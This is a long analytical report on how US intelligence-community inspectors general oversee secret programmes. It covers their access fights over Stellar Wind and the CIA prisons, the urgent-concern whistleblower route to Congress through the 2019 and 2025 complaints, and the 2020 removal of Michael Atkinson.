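The five IGs found that secrecy had weakened the government's own checks on the programme. Until he left in May 2003, John Yoo, who wrote the first legal opinions, was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel whom the White House had given access to the programme. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, never got access and learned of Yoo's work from the press. The Justice Department's IG concluded that the limits on access had kept the department from properly reviewing the programme's legality in its early phase. The limits also left the department without advice from the lawyers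 best placed to judge whether prosecutors had to disclose material from the programme to defendants. Oversight staff at the DNI's office got access too late to take much part in overseeing the programme.

The findings on how the NSA ran the programme were more favourable. The NSA's IG found no evidence of intentional misuse. The CIA's IG could not determine how useful the programme had been to the CIA, because the agency had not routinely recorded when the programme's reports helped an operation.

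Five former senior officials declined interviews or did not reply:

- David Addington, counsel to the Vice President
- Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff
- John Ashcroft, the Attorney General
- John Yoo, of the Office of Legal Counsel
- George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence

Paul Wolfowitz, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, separately turned down a request from the Defense Department's IG. The NSA's IG asked the White House for records of meetings about the programme and had received no response by the time the report was finished.

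Because of these refusals, the Justice Department's IG could not determine how Yoo came to work directly with the White House, or how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more of his lawyers to be read in. By 2009 all of the main decision-makers had left government, which made it easier for them to refuse. An earlier inquiry might have got more cooperation from them, although Addington and Card worked in the White House, which has no IG.

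The President could also stop an inquiry by refusing to give the investigators access to the programme. In 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, opened an inquiry into their role in the programme. It closed the inquiry within months because its staff could not get clearances. Gonzales, by then Attorney General, told the Senate that the President had made the decision to refuse them. The office got its clearances late in 2007, under a new Attorney General, and had not finished its review when the five IGs reported.

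Most of what the IGs learned stayed classified. The public received a short summary in 2009 and a partly declassified version of the full report in 2015. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version* attributes the 2015 release to a freedom of information lawsuit by The New York Times.

### The CIA's secret prisons

The CIA captured its first important al-Qaeda prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in March 2002. That August, with the Justice Department's approval, it began subjecting him to waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The President had appointed the agency's IG, John Helgerson, the Senate had confirmed him, and he had a statutory right to all the agency's records, but nobody told him about the programme for months.

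In November 2002, the CIA's head of operations told the office of John Helgerson, the agency's inspector general, that the CIA was detaining and interrogating suspected terrorists abroad. He also said he had just sent a team to investigate an incident at one of the sites, where a prisoner named Gul Rahman had died that month. In January 2003, he passed on allegations that staff had used unauthorised techniques on another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked Helgerson to investigate. Employees had also come to the inspector general's office on their own, worried that the agency was violating human rights. Helgerson opened a review that month.

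Once Helgerson knew about the programme, he got extensive access to it. He completed his review, the CIA Office of the Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities*, on 7 May 2004. It covers September 2001 to October 2003. According to its appendix on procedures and resources, his staff conducted more than 100 interviews, including one with the CIA director, and reviewed over 38,000 pages of documents. They also visited interrogation sites and went abroad to examine 92 videotapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogations.

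The CIA's interrogation tapes show why an inspector needs to see the underlying evidence. Eleven were blank, two were blank except for a minute or two, and two were broken. By comparing the tapes with written logs and cables, the investigators identified a 21-hour gap that included two waterboarding sessions. They also counted 83 applications of water to Abu Zubaydah. The CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005, so nobody can repeat the review.

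The review's main findings fall under a few heads:

- **Unauthorised methods.** Interrogators had threatened prisoners with a handgun and a power drill, staged mock executions, blown smoke to make prisoners vomit, and used other techniques that headquarters apparently had not approved, as a summary of the CIA Office of the Inspector General's *Special Review* (2004) lists.
- **Waterboarding.** The CIA had waterboarded three men. Interrogators poured far more water, far more often, than the Justice Department's opinion had described. They applied it 183 times to one of the three, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed.
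- **Weak control.** In the programme's first months staff had little formal guidance on detention or interrogation. The director issued guidelines in January 2003, after Rahman's death.
- **Uncertain results.** Prisoners had provided valuable intelligence, but Helgerson could not readily show that particular techniques had produced information unobtainable by other means. He found no evidence that the plots they described were imminent.

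Helgerson obtained papers more easily than Brenner did. He could read the legal opinion and compare it with what the interrogators had done, and some of his most serious findings came from that comparison.

Even so, the inspector general depended on the CIA for much of what he was told. The Senate intelligence committee's 2014 study of the programme concluded that CIA staff had given his office inaccurate information about how well the interrogations worked, and that some of it ended up in his report. The CIA disputed much of the study. The committee also noted that the agency had held at least 22 prisoners before it briefed him. By then the methods were in use and one man had died, so even a perfect review would have come too late for the prisoners already subjected to them.

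### The fight over "all records"

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave most federal IGs access to "all records" of their agencies. For years the Justice Department's IG had received even its most restricted files on that basis. In 2010 lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the department, began to argue that "all" had limits. They said that other laws restricted three kinds of material:

- evidence given to grand juries, which decide in secret whether to bring serious criminal charges
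- the contents of wiretaps
- consumer credit information that the FBI obtains in national security cases

The FBI began reviewing files before handing them over so that its lawyers could remove these records. That delayed several reviews, including one of the department's detention of material witnesses after the September 11 attacks. The Attorney General or the deputy then gave the IG permission to see the records case by case. Michael Horowitz, who became IG in 2012, eventually got the records he needed, but he objected that he had to ask permission from the leaders of the department he was inspecting, and that they could refuse next time. In August 2014, 47 IGs complained to Congress in a joint letter about obstruction at several agencies.

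The Office of Legal Counsel settled the question inside the executive branch in July 2015, mostly in the FBI's favour. It decided that the department could give the IG these records for many purposes, such as investigating misconduct by agents, but not for every audit or review the IG might want to do. The three secrecy laws contained detailed bans on disclosure and listed exceptions, none of which named the IG. The office held that the general words "all records" were not clear enough to override such specific bans.

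Congress disagreed and passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which became law in December 2016. Its "notwithstanding" clause now lets most IGs obtain records despite such secrecy laws. Grand jury material is a partial exception, because IGs outside the Justice Department still need the Attorney General's approval to get it.

Among the intelligence IGs, the Act covers only those who work under the 1978 Act. They serve at the NSA, the Defense Department's three other intelligence agencies, and departments such as Justice and Homeland Security. The Act does not cover the CIA's IG or the IC IG, whose powers come from separate laws. It also left in place the powers of the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General to block sensitive inquiries.

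Horowitz waited six years for FBI records, but he had a large advantage over Brenner and Helgerson because he knew what was being withheld. He could name the records, publish the legal argument against him and ask Congress for a better law. His dispute is easy to document for the same reason.

### An inspector has to know what to ask for

Every access right in these cases applies only when the IG makes a request. An IG who has never heard of a programme cannot request its files, appeal against a refusal, or report the refusal to Congress. Even a perfectly worded access clause would not have helped the NSA's IG in December 2001 or the CIA's in September 2002, because both needed someone with a duty to tell them about the programmes.

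Neither IG discovered the programme through an inspection. Hayden persuaded the White House to let him tell Brenner, and the CIA's head of operations told Helgerson. Employees with doubts can also alert an IG, as the CIA case shows, but only about what they have been allowed to see. The known cases are all programmes that IGs eventually gained access to, and any that ended without an IG hearing of them would be missing from the record. Three cases therefore can't show how often IGs are kept out, and they probably make IGs' access look better than it is.

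The obvious remedy is to require the agency to give the IG a complete list of its programmes and keep it up to date. Congress already receives something similar under Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Defense Department must send it a yearly report on "special access programs", the department's name for its compartmented programmes, and notify it before a new one begins. The Secretary can leave out especially sensitive details and give them only to the senior members of the defence committees. The section does not require the department to send the report to an IG.

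With a list of programmes, the IG could choose what to inspect without waiting for a scandal or for a manager to volunteer information. If the NSA had been required to add each new programme within, say, ten days, its IG would have known about Stellar Wind by mid-October 2001 and could have pressed for written rules before the first violations. A list also makes concealment riskier, because an official who signs an incomplete one has made a false statement and can't later say that nobody asked.

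But the people with the strongest reasons to hide a programme may control the list. The White House controlled Stellar Wind, and Hayden could not read in his own IG without its approval. If the President had told him to leave the programme off the list, he would have had to choose between the President's order and the statute. The list would help only if the law gave him no discretion, and it might not help even then.

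Entries can also be accurate but uninformative. "Counterterrorism signals collection" would have described Stellar Wind fairly without telling an IG that the NSA was bypassing a court. The central paragraph of the authorisation also went through seven versions. A useful entry would need to give the legal basis, with the legal opinion attached, and someone would have to revise it whenever the terms changed.

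A list also would not reveal misconduct inside a programme that the IG already knows about. An entry for the CIA's detention programme would not have mentioned the power drill. Helgerson's staff learned about such incidents from allegations, interviews and cables. That work took time, and an IG with several hundred entries and a few cleared investigators would have to leave most of the entries unread.

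An IG can check a list of secret programmes against other records. Programmes are harder to keep out of those records because they need money, contractors, computers and people. A security officer for Stellar Wind kept a record of everyone cleared for it, and by the summer of 2002 that record had more than 500 names. An IG entitled to see every such record, even with the programmes' names blacked out, could have noticed that hundreds of NSA employees had joined a compartment that was on no list, and asked what it was.

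## How does a complaint about a secret activity reach Congress?

An employee who finds something wrong inside a compartment can tell very few people, and giving the details to a member of Congress without permission could end their career or lead to prosecution. The main lawful route to Congress is the "urgent concern" procedure, in which the complaint goes to the IG and then the DNI. Two complaints, one from 2019 and one from 2025, were held up at the DNI's office.

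### The procedure, step by step

A complainant must work for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors, or be on loan to an agency. Since December 2024, former employees can also complain about events from their time in the job. The statute, which PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces with its amendments, recognises three kinds of urgent concern:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of the law in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity, provided that it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about policy
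- a false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, or the deliberate withholding of such a fact
- a reprisal, or a threat of one, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern

The tapped cable in the earlier example would fall under the first heading because the agency was recording domestic calls without a court order. If an analyst objected only that tapping cables was bad foreign policy, the complaint would not qualify.

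A complaint that goes smoothly passes through four steps:

1. **Filing.** The employee gives the IC IG a written complaint. If writing isn't feasible, the IG must make a written record of what the employee says.
2. **Confirmation.** The employee confirms to the IG that they intend to report the matter to Congress.
3. **Credibility.** Within 14 days of that confirmation, the IG decides whether the complaint "appears credible" and sends the decision and the complaint to the DNI.
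4. **Forwarding.** The DNI has seven days to send everything to the intelligence committees. The DNI may add comments, but the clause gives no option of keeping the complaint back.

The IG must also tell the employee about each action within three days of taking it.

Until December 2024, the 14 days started when the IG received the complaint. Now, if an employee files in January and confirms in March, the period starts in March. This gives the IG more time when a complainant is undecided or still gathering evidence, but an employee who doesn't know about the confirmation step could wait months without the period starting.

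The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* sets out a similar procedure for employees to use at other IGs' offices. For example, someone at the NSA can go to the Defense Department's IG, and someone at the FBI can go to the Justice Department's. The head of the department or agency must then forward the complaint within seven days.

### Going to the committees directly

An employee can still take a complaint directly to the intelligence committees if the IG does not find it credible or sends the DNI an inaccurate version, so a mistaken or timid IG alone cannot keep it from Congress.

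However, before contacting the committees, the employee must give the DNI, through the IG, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact them. The employee must also obtain directions from the DNI, again through the IG, on how to do so securely, and follow them. Some directions are clearly necessary, because a complaint about a compartment can't go by ordinary email, and somebody has to say which room is secure enough and which committee staff may be in it.

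The statute sets no deadline for the DNI to give these directions. If the DNI doesn't respond, the employee still may not go to Congress, even though the DNI has not refused. The law also bars courts from reviewing any "action taken" by the DNI or the IG under the procedure, but a court would have to settle whether that includes a failure to act.

While waiting, the employee may tell a member or staffer of either committee that they have filed a complaint and on what date. The committee can then start asking questions, although it won't know what the complaint is about.

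### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On 25 July 2019, President Trump spoke by phone with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. On 12 August, an intelligence employee filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson's office. The employee had not heard the call, but had been told by White House officials that Trump pressed Zelenskyy to investigate Joe Biden, a potential election rival, and Biden's son Hunter.

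Atkinson sent the complaint to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, on 26 August. He had found some signs of "arguable political bias" in the complainant but concluded that the allegations appeared credible. It was harder to show that a president's telephone call was an urgent concern, because the definition then covered only problems with an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the DNI. Atkinson reasoned that the DNI leads the agencies that protect the country against foreign interference in its elections, and that seeking such interference could expose a senior official to serious counterintelligence risks.

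Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint. His general counsel instead asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for advice. This was the office whose opinion on Stellar Wind the NSA's IG had not been allowed to read. Its reply is dated 3 September. *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concludes that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the President does not belong to the intelligence community and a diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity. Maguire therefore had no duty to forward it within seven days. On this view, the IC IG's job is to check how the agencies do their work, which includes protecting elections from foreign interference, and not to do that work himself. The office did not dispute Atkinson's finding that the complaint was credible. It said that possible crimes outside the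 intelligence agencies should go to the Justice Department, which had already referred this one to its Criminal Division.

This was a respectable reading of the old definition, but it meant that lawyers working for the President had decided that Congress need not receive a complaint about him. According to the complainant, Trump had also asked for Ukrainian investigators to meet William Barr, the Attorney General, who ran the department that gave the advice.

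On 9 September Atkinson told the House intelligence committee by letter that the complaint existed. The next day Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, insisted in a letter to Maguire that the law required him to forward the complaint. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence answered both intelligence committees on 13 September by repeating the Justice Department's reasoning (ODNI 2019). The administration relented later that month, declassifying the underlying documents and releasing the Office of Legal Counsel's original opinion in full on 26 September. The House impeached Trump in December, and he removed Atkinson the following April.

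The complaint still reached Congress because Atkinson wrote to the committee about it on 9 September, after the formal procedure had stopped. Without his letter, the committee couldn't have pressed for a document it didn't know existed.

### The argument over Atkinson's inquiry

The dispute returned on 13 April 2026, when the House Intelligence Committee announced the release of two transcripts of Atkinson's closed testimony from 2019 (*Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson*, 2026). The same day, Tulsi Gabbard, by then the DNI, published documents from his inquiry and a statement accusing him of helping to manufacture a conspiracy against Trump.

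The statement, ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), objects that Atkinson's office interviewed only four people: the complainant, a friend of the complainant who had worked on a 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference, and two character references. None, it says, had first-hand knowledge of the call. It adds that Atkinson knew from the first day that a record of the call existed but never asked for it. It also says the complainant had spoken to Democratic staff on the House committee before filing, and did not mention this when investigators asked who else knew.

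The usual defence is that Atkinson was answering a narrower question. An IG at this stage has to decide whether a complaint "appears credible", not prove it, as Fox News pointed out in its coverage of the documents. Atkinson had called his own work preliminary and told the committee that he had not established whether the alleged events took place. On 15 April, the DNI's office sent a criminal referral to the Justice Department. Responding to reports of the referral, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, maintained that the complainant "followed all the rules" (Himes, 2026).

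The objection that the complaint relied on second-hand evidence is weak. The complainant had admitted this in writing, the Office of Legal Counsel called the account hearsay in 2019, and the statute does not require first-hand knowledge. If employees could report only misconduct they had witnessed themselves, they could hardly ever report a superior.

A better criticism is that Atkinson never requested the call record. The allegation concerned what two people had said, and a written record of their conversation existed. He had no right to demand White House papers, and the NSA's IG had received no answer from the White House to a similar request about Stellar Wind. But asking would have taken very little effort, and he could have reported a refusal to the committees. The complainant's silence about the committee staff also matters, because it kept from Atkinson a fact relevant to possible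 bias. Neither point shows that Atkinson broke the law or that Congress should not have seen the complaint.

Gabbard's statement also accuses Atkinson of sending the complaint to Congress in defiance of the Justice Department, but its own chronology describes only a letter telling the House committee that the complaint existed.

### Who decides what is an urgent concern?

On 15 March 2022, Congress gave the IG "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. Under this clause, a DNI can no longer ask the Justice Department for a second opinion and rely on it to hold a complaint back, as Maguire did.

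In December 2022 Congress also widened the definition. A problem now qualifies if it concerns a federal intelligence activity and is a matter of national security, even if the activity is outside the DNI's responsibility and no classified information is involved. This removes part of the Justice Department's 2019 argument. A lawyer could still say that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity, but that opinion would no longer settle the matter.

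Congress made both changes to the parallel procedure for other agencies, but readers who look it up may miss them. In the same month, Congress reorganised that part of the Code using an older text, so the 2022 changes appear in a note in the U.S. Code, while the body still has the old definition.

The sole-authority clause covers only the decision about whether a complaint is an urgent concern. It does not require the DNI to issue security directions, and it does not let anyone sue a DNI who ignores the seven-day limit. It also does not resolve constitutional objections. In a footnote to its 2019 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel noted its earlier concerns about laws that require officials below the President to give classified information to Congress. A future president could raise the same objection even if the IG had found a complaint urgent and credible.

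### The complaint against Tulsi Gabbard

The next test concerned the DNI personally. In 2025 an intelligence employee complained about the handling of a highly classified intelligence report. The complaint made two allegations:

- that someone had restricted the report's distribution for political purposes
- that an intelligence agency's general counsel's office had failed, also for political purposes, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department

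The first allegation was against Gabbard. The complainant's lawyer told CBS News, in *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*, that Gabbard had taken a paper copy of the report to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and had told the NSA to send the details only to Gabbard herself. The report described an intercepted call in which two foreigners discussed someone close to Trump. Analysts could not tell whether the callers were gossiping or deliberately spreading false information.

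News reports differ about whose general counsel the second allegation concerns. Klepper (2026), in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*, took it to be Gabbard's own. The IG's letter to Congress refers to the office of "the responsible IC element", which suggests the general counsel of the agency that handled the report.

Most of the dates below come from that letter, which Christopher Fox, the current IC IG, sent on 2 February 2026. The complainant's lawyers quote it at length and add some dates in *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit that represents people who report wrongdoing.

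| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The employee sends the IG's office a one-page complaint |
| 21 May 2025 | The employee completes the filing with highly classified evidence |
| 4 June 2025 | Tamara Johnson, the acting IG, finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot determine whether they appear credible |
| 6 June 2025 | The employee asks to go to the committees directly, and the IG's counsel asks the DNI's acting general counsel for security directions |
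| 9 June 2025 | Johnson finds the first allegation not credible and still cannot assess the second |
| 17 October 2025 | Fox receives a briefing on the complaint, the day after taking office |
| 4 December 2025 | Fox raises the missing directions with Gabbard |
| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard approves delivery to Congress |
| 2 or 3 February 2026 | The Gang of Eight get access to a redacted copy |

The Gang of Eight are the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. They had to hand the complaint back after reading it and could not take notes.

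Some people conflated Johnson's two findings in the public debate. After receiving new evidence, which remains secret, she rejected the allegation about restricting the report. Fox agreed with her, writing that the complainant could not have known why the distribution was limited and had offered only speculation. Neither found the second allegation false. Johnson could not assess whether it appeared credible, and the office closed the case administratively in June 2025 and took no further steps.

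Johnson's memo of 9 June did not affect the employee's right to go to the committees, as Fox's letter acknowledges. The lawyers say that nobody told their client about the memo until February 2026, although the statute appears to have required notice within three days.

#### Why it took eight months

The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'* reports three of the reasons Fox gave for the delay: the complexity of the classified material, the government shutdown that began in October, and the change of IG. The Independent reports that the White House also reviewed the complaint for a possible claim of executive privilege, the President's right to keep some internal communications confidential. Fox called the underlying report the most sensitive that his office had ever received with an urgent concern. The agency that produced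 it would normally have described it to the Gang of Eight only orally.

He also explained in his letter that the IG's office had asked for directions at least once a month since June. When Fox raised the matter on 4 December, Gabbard told him that her former acting general counsel had never mentioned it to her. She promised to provide the directions as soon as practicable.

The shutdown and the change of IG explain little of the delay, because both came in October, when the request was already four months old. Gabbard took another eight weeks to approve delivery after she certainly knew about the request. The sensitivity of the report is a better reason for moving slowly, but the Gang of Eight exists to hear about such matters. If Gabbard's account is right, one official below her held up the complaint for months by not passing on a message.

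On 7 February, Gabbard publicly called it "a blatant lie" that she had hidden the complaint in a safe, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. She said she had never possessed it, had first seen it two weeks earlier, and had then reviewed it to give guidance on sharing it. She blamed the complainant for putting highly sensitive information in the complaint itself. The lawyers answer that the original page contained no compartmented information and that the IG's investigators asked for the rest.

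Gabbard also rejected the claim by Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, that the law had required her to send the complaint within 21 days, 14 for the IG and seven for the DNI. She said this limit applied only to complaints that the IG had found both urgent and credible.

The statute partly supports both Warner and Gabbard. It requires the IG to decide "whether" a complaint appears credible and, on "making such a determination", to send it to the DNI, who must forward every complaint received from the IG. Read literally, that includes complaints the IG finds not credible, as Warner argues. But Congress would have had less reason to create a direct route for those complaints if the DNI had to forward them anyway, which supports Gabbard's reading. Neither reading clearly covers a case in which the IG cannot decide whether a complaint is credible.

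#### The directions that did not come

The statute gives a complainant a way to contact the committees in person, and delivery to the Gang of Eight did not provide one. On 9 February, in Whistleblower Aid's *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026), the lawyers told the committees' leaders that their client still had no usable directions for doing so. The DNI's general counsel, Jack Dever, had written to them that the law set no timetable for providing directions. He also maintained that the complainant could tell Congress that the complaint existed, but not what was in it.

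Dever was right about the timetable, but his second point confuses two rights. Anyone who has filed a complaint may tell the committees that it exists, without directions from the DNI. An employee whose complaint the IG has not found credible may also submit "the complaint or information" itself after receiving the DNI's directions. The lawyers threatened to sue if they heard nothing by 13 February.

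On 24 February Warner and Himes wrote to Gabbard that the directions were still missing. They added that members of the Gang of Eight had asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, but her office had refused to provide an unredacted copy because of "the assertion of executive privilege" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They called this unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked whether the President had asserted the privilege himself. Press reports had identified the person discussed in the call as Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm this, but argued that if it was true, the privilege could not apply because Kushner was not a senior official in the administration.

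The Republican chairmen of both committees, Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, had by then read the redacted complaint and dismissed it as not credible. Warner said the redactions were too heavy for him to judge the complaint. There appears to be no public record that the complainant ever received directions. By June 2026 an acting director had replaced Gabbard, according to *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

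### The person the complaint has to pass

Atkinson found the first complaint credible, while Johnson rejected half of the second and could not assess the rest. But both complaints had to pass through an official with a personal reason to stop them. Maguire answered to the President, who was the subject of the 2019 complaint, and Gabbard was herself the subject of the 2025 complaint.

The 2022 clause worked in one respect. Fox wrote that he would probably not have called the 2025 complaint an urgent concern, but that he had to respect his predecessor's lawful decision. Gabbard's office did not ask the Justice Department to overrule Johnson. The delay came at a different step, for which the law set no deadline, and it held up the complaint for longer than the Justice Department's opinion had held up the 2019 one. Atkinson told the House committee about the 2019 complaint six days after that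 opinion, and the complaint was public within the month. Nobody formally refused the 2025 complainant, so for months there was no decision to challenge.

Congress recognised this problem in the parallel procedure. An agency head who decides that a complaint creates a conflict of interest must return it to the IG, who sends it to the DNI instead. Letting the agency head decide whether there is a conflict is a weakness, but the procedure does provide another route for the complaint. The IC IG's statute has no such clause, and copying this one would not help, because a complaint about the DNI would go back to the DNI.

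A deadline would be more useful. If the IG could give security directions when the DNI hadn't done so within seven days, the 2025 complainant could probably have met the committees that June. Cotton and Crawford might still have dismissed the complaint, but they would have done so eight months earlier and after hearing from the complainant.

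## What protects the office's independence, and what changed after the 2020 removal?

President Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson nearly seven months after Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that the Ukraine complaint existed. The law had given Atkinson considerable control over his office, and only the President could remove him, but it placed few limits on the President's power to do so. Congress tightened the rules on removal in December 2022.

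### Appointment, staff and money

The President nominates the IC IG, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. Under the U.S. Code, the President must choose "without regard to political affiliation" and consider integrity, a record of following security rules, and experience in intelligence or national security. A nominee also needs proven ability in a relevant field, such as accounting, law or investigations. These criteria should rule out a campaign donor with no relevant experience, but a loyal ally with a law degree and a few years at an agency could still qualify. In practice, only the Senate can enforce the criteria.

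Senate confirmation also stops the DNI from choosing the inspector, as CIA directors chose theirs until 1989. Senators can question the nominee and reject one they think is too close to the administration, though a majority from the President's party may not want to. An IG does not necessarily favour the President who made the appointment. Trump, for example, had appointed Atkinson, the IG he removed in 2020.

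Once in office, the IC IG has three protections against pressure from the DNI.

The IG must appoint a lawyer who reports to the IG, or borrow one from another IG or from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. Otherwise the IG would have to ask the DNI's lawyers whether the DNI's staff may withhold a file. But the lawyer's advice cannot bind the DNI. In 2019, Atkinson concluded that the Ukraine complaint was an urgent concern, but Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, followed the Justice Department's contrary advice.

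**Control of staff.** The IG has the final say on hiring and most other personnel decisions in the office. The law also requires the IG to build a "career cadre" large enough to give the office continuity and objectivity. Investigators on loan from the agencies would be less independent, because they would have a reason to go easy on managers at the agencies they expect to return to. But the IG can hire only within the money and posts that the DNI allocates, so the DNI could still leave the office too small to do much.

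Congress can see when the DNI proposes a smaller budget for the IG's office than the IG requested. The intelligence budget must include a separate account for the office. For example, if the IG asks for $20 million and the DNI proposes $12 million, the DNI must send both figures to the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers, along with any comments from the IG on whether the lower amount would "substantially inhibit" the office's work. Congress can restore the money but is not required to.

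The IG has these protections but works under the DNI's "general supervision". The statute does not define that term, but it is hard to read as including the direction of individual inquiries, because another clause has the IG plan and conduct them "independently". Congress also created a separate power to cancel an inquiry, with a duty to explain its use, and would not have needed to if general supervision already included that power. The DNI does have practical influence, because the DNI also supplies the IG's offices, equipment and communications.

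The IC IG has no fixed term and serves until death, resignation or removal by the President. A new president therefore inherits the previous president's inspector and can replace that person at once. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting IGs across the government on 20 January 1981, his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2023) describes complaints from both parties that he was treating IGs as political appointees. The complaints subsided after he renominated five of the IGs he had removed. Later presidents left IGs in place when they took office, but this was only a custom, and it ended in January 2025.

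### The removal of 3 April 2020

On 3 April 2020, Trump wrote to the House and Senate intelligence committees that he was removing Atkinson. The law then required him to give the committees "the reasons for the removal" at least 30 days before it took effect. The only reason he gave was that it was "vital" to have the fullest confidence in IGs, and that this was "no longer the case with regard to this inspector general". According to NPR's *President Trump fires Intelligence Community Inspector General Michael Atkinson* (2020), the letter made the removal effective "30 days from today", which would have been 3 May.

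The 30 days were supposed to give Congress time to object while the IG was still at work. But the administration put Atkinson on paid leave immediately. Two congressional officials confirmed this to the Associated Press, and one said Atkinson had learned of his removal only that night (Jalonick, Freking and Riechmann, 2020, *Trump suggests firing watchdog was payback for impeachment*). He formally remained the IC IG for another month but could not open an inquiry, sign a report or protect an investigation already under way.

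Thomas Monheim, the general counsel of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, took over as acting IG. Trump promised to later nominate someone "who has my full confidence". Monheim was still acting IG more than a year after the removal, when he signed the IC IG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021), dated 30 April 2021. Nothing suggests that he did the job badly, but an acting IG has not gone through Senate confirmation for the post and may have less protection against being replaced.

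Days later, Trump displaced Glenn Fine, the acting IG of the Defense Department, by naming someone else to act in the post. Because Fine was only acting, the President could replace him without following the notice procedure for a confirmed IG. The New York City Bar Association's *Protecting the Independence of the Federal Inspector General Offices* (2020) called for Congress to hold hearings on the two removals.

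On 15 May, Trump told Congress that he intended to remove Steven Linick, the State Department's IG, and again said he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in the person he was removing.

### Trump's reasons and Atkinson's answer

Trump was much more forthcoming with reporters than he had been with the committees. At a briefing the day after the letter, a journalist asked whether Atkinson had simply been doing his job. According to the White House transcript, Trump answered that he had done "a terrible job" by taking a "fake report" to Congress, and added that he was "Not a big Trump fan". He made three more specific complaints:

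- Atkinson had never asked to see him about the complaint.
- The administration had offered to let Atkinson see the record of the call with Ukraine's president, and he should have looked at it.
- Atkinson had rushed, although there was no hurry and he had found signs of political bias in the complainant.

Most of Trump's reasons for the dismissal are weak. The report was not fake, and as Jalonick and colleagues observed, the call record Trump later released largely supported it. An IG who privately consulted the subject of a complaint before deciding whether it was credible would be doing the job badly. Atkinson also had reason to hurry, because the law gave him 14 days to decide. Trump's objection about the call record has more substance, since Atkinson never requested it, but Trump did not explain when anyone had offered it to Atkinson.

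Atkinson replied on Sunday 5 April in a statement reported in CNN's *Former intelligence community watchdog addresses recent firing* (2020). He wrote that it was hard not to think he had lost the President's confidence for having "faithfully discharged my legal obligations as an independent and impartial Inspector General", and he urged other government employees not to let his removal silence them.

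In his statement, Atkinson wrote that he understood the President could remove IGs "for cause", according to Good Morning America's *Inspector general fired by Trump urges whistleblowers to keep speaking out*. But his statute contained no for-cause rule, which would have limited removal to grounds such as misconduct or incapacity. Trump's claim to reporters that he had "the absolute right" to remove him was much closer to the statute's text.

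### The reaction in Congress

Democrats immediately condemned the removal. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called it unconscionable during a pandemic, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi warned it would discourage others from speaking up. Republicans' criticism was narrower. Susan Collins found the letter unpersuasive and the removal unwarranted. Richard Burr, the committee's chairman, said an IG must be free to work without internal or external pressure. Chuck Grassley wanted more details.

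Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's IG, defended Atkinson's integrity and his handling of the complaint on behalf of the IGs' council. Attorney General William Barr gave a different account in a television interview on 9 April. In a letter published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats, Adam Schiff and Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the House intelligence and judiciary committees, accused Barr of having "blatantly mischaracterized" Atkinson's conduct and asked Horowitz and another Justice Department official to investigate.

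On 8 April, three Republican and five Democratic senators wrote to Trump. *Warner Joins Grassley in Bipartisan Call to Safeguard Inspector General Independence* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2020) reproduces the letter. The senators argued that merely stating a loss of confidence did not satisfy the law, and that placing Atkinson on immediate leave had "effectively" removed him before the notice period ended. They asked for detailed reasons by 13 April. They also asked how it could be lawful to name an acting IG before the 30 days had passed.

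The senators were right about the purpose of the notice period. It was harder to say whether Trump had broken the law, because a federal appeals court had already considered the same kind of letter and use of leave and had found nothing it could order the government to undo.

### Gerald Walpin's removal in 2009

Gerald Walpin was the IG of the Corporation for National and Community Service, a small agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. On 10 June 2009, Norman Eisen, President Obama's special counsel for ethics, phoned him and gave him an hour to resign or lose his job. When Walpin asked why, Eisen said it was "time to move on". Walpin would not choose, and the White House put him on leave and cut off his access to his office, staff and email that day.

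Obama notified Congress the next day. He wrote that it was vital to have the fullest confidence in IGs and that he no longer had it in Walpin. Trump used almost exactly the same words 11 years later.

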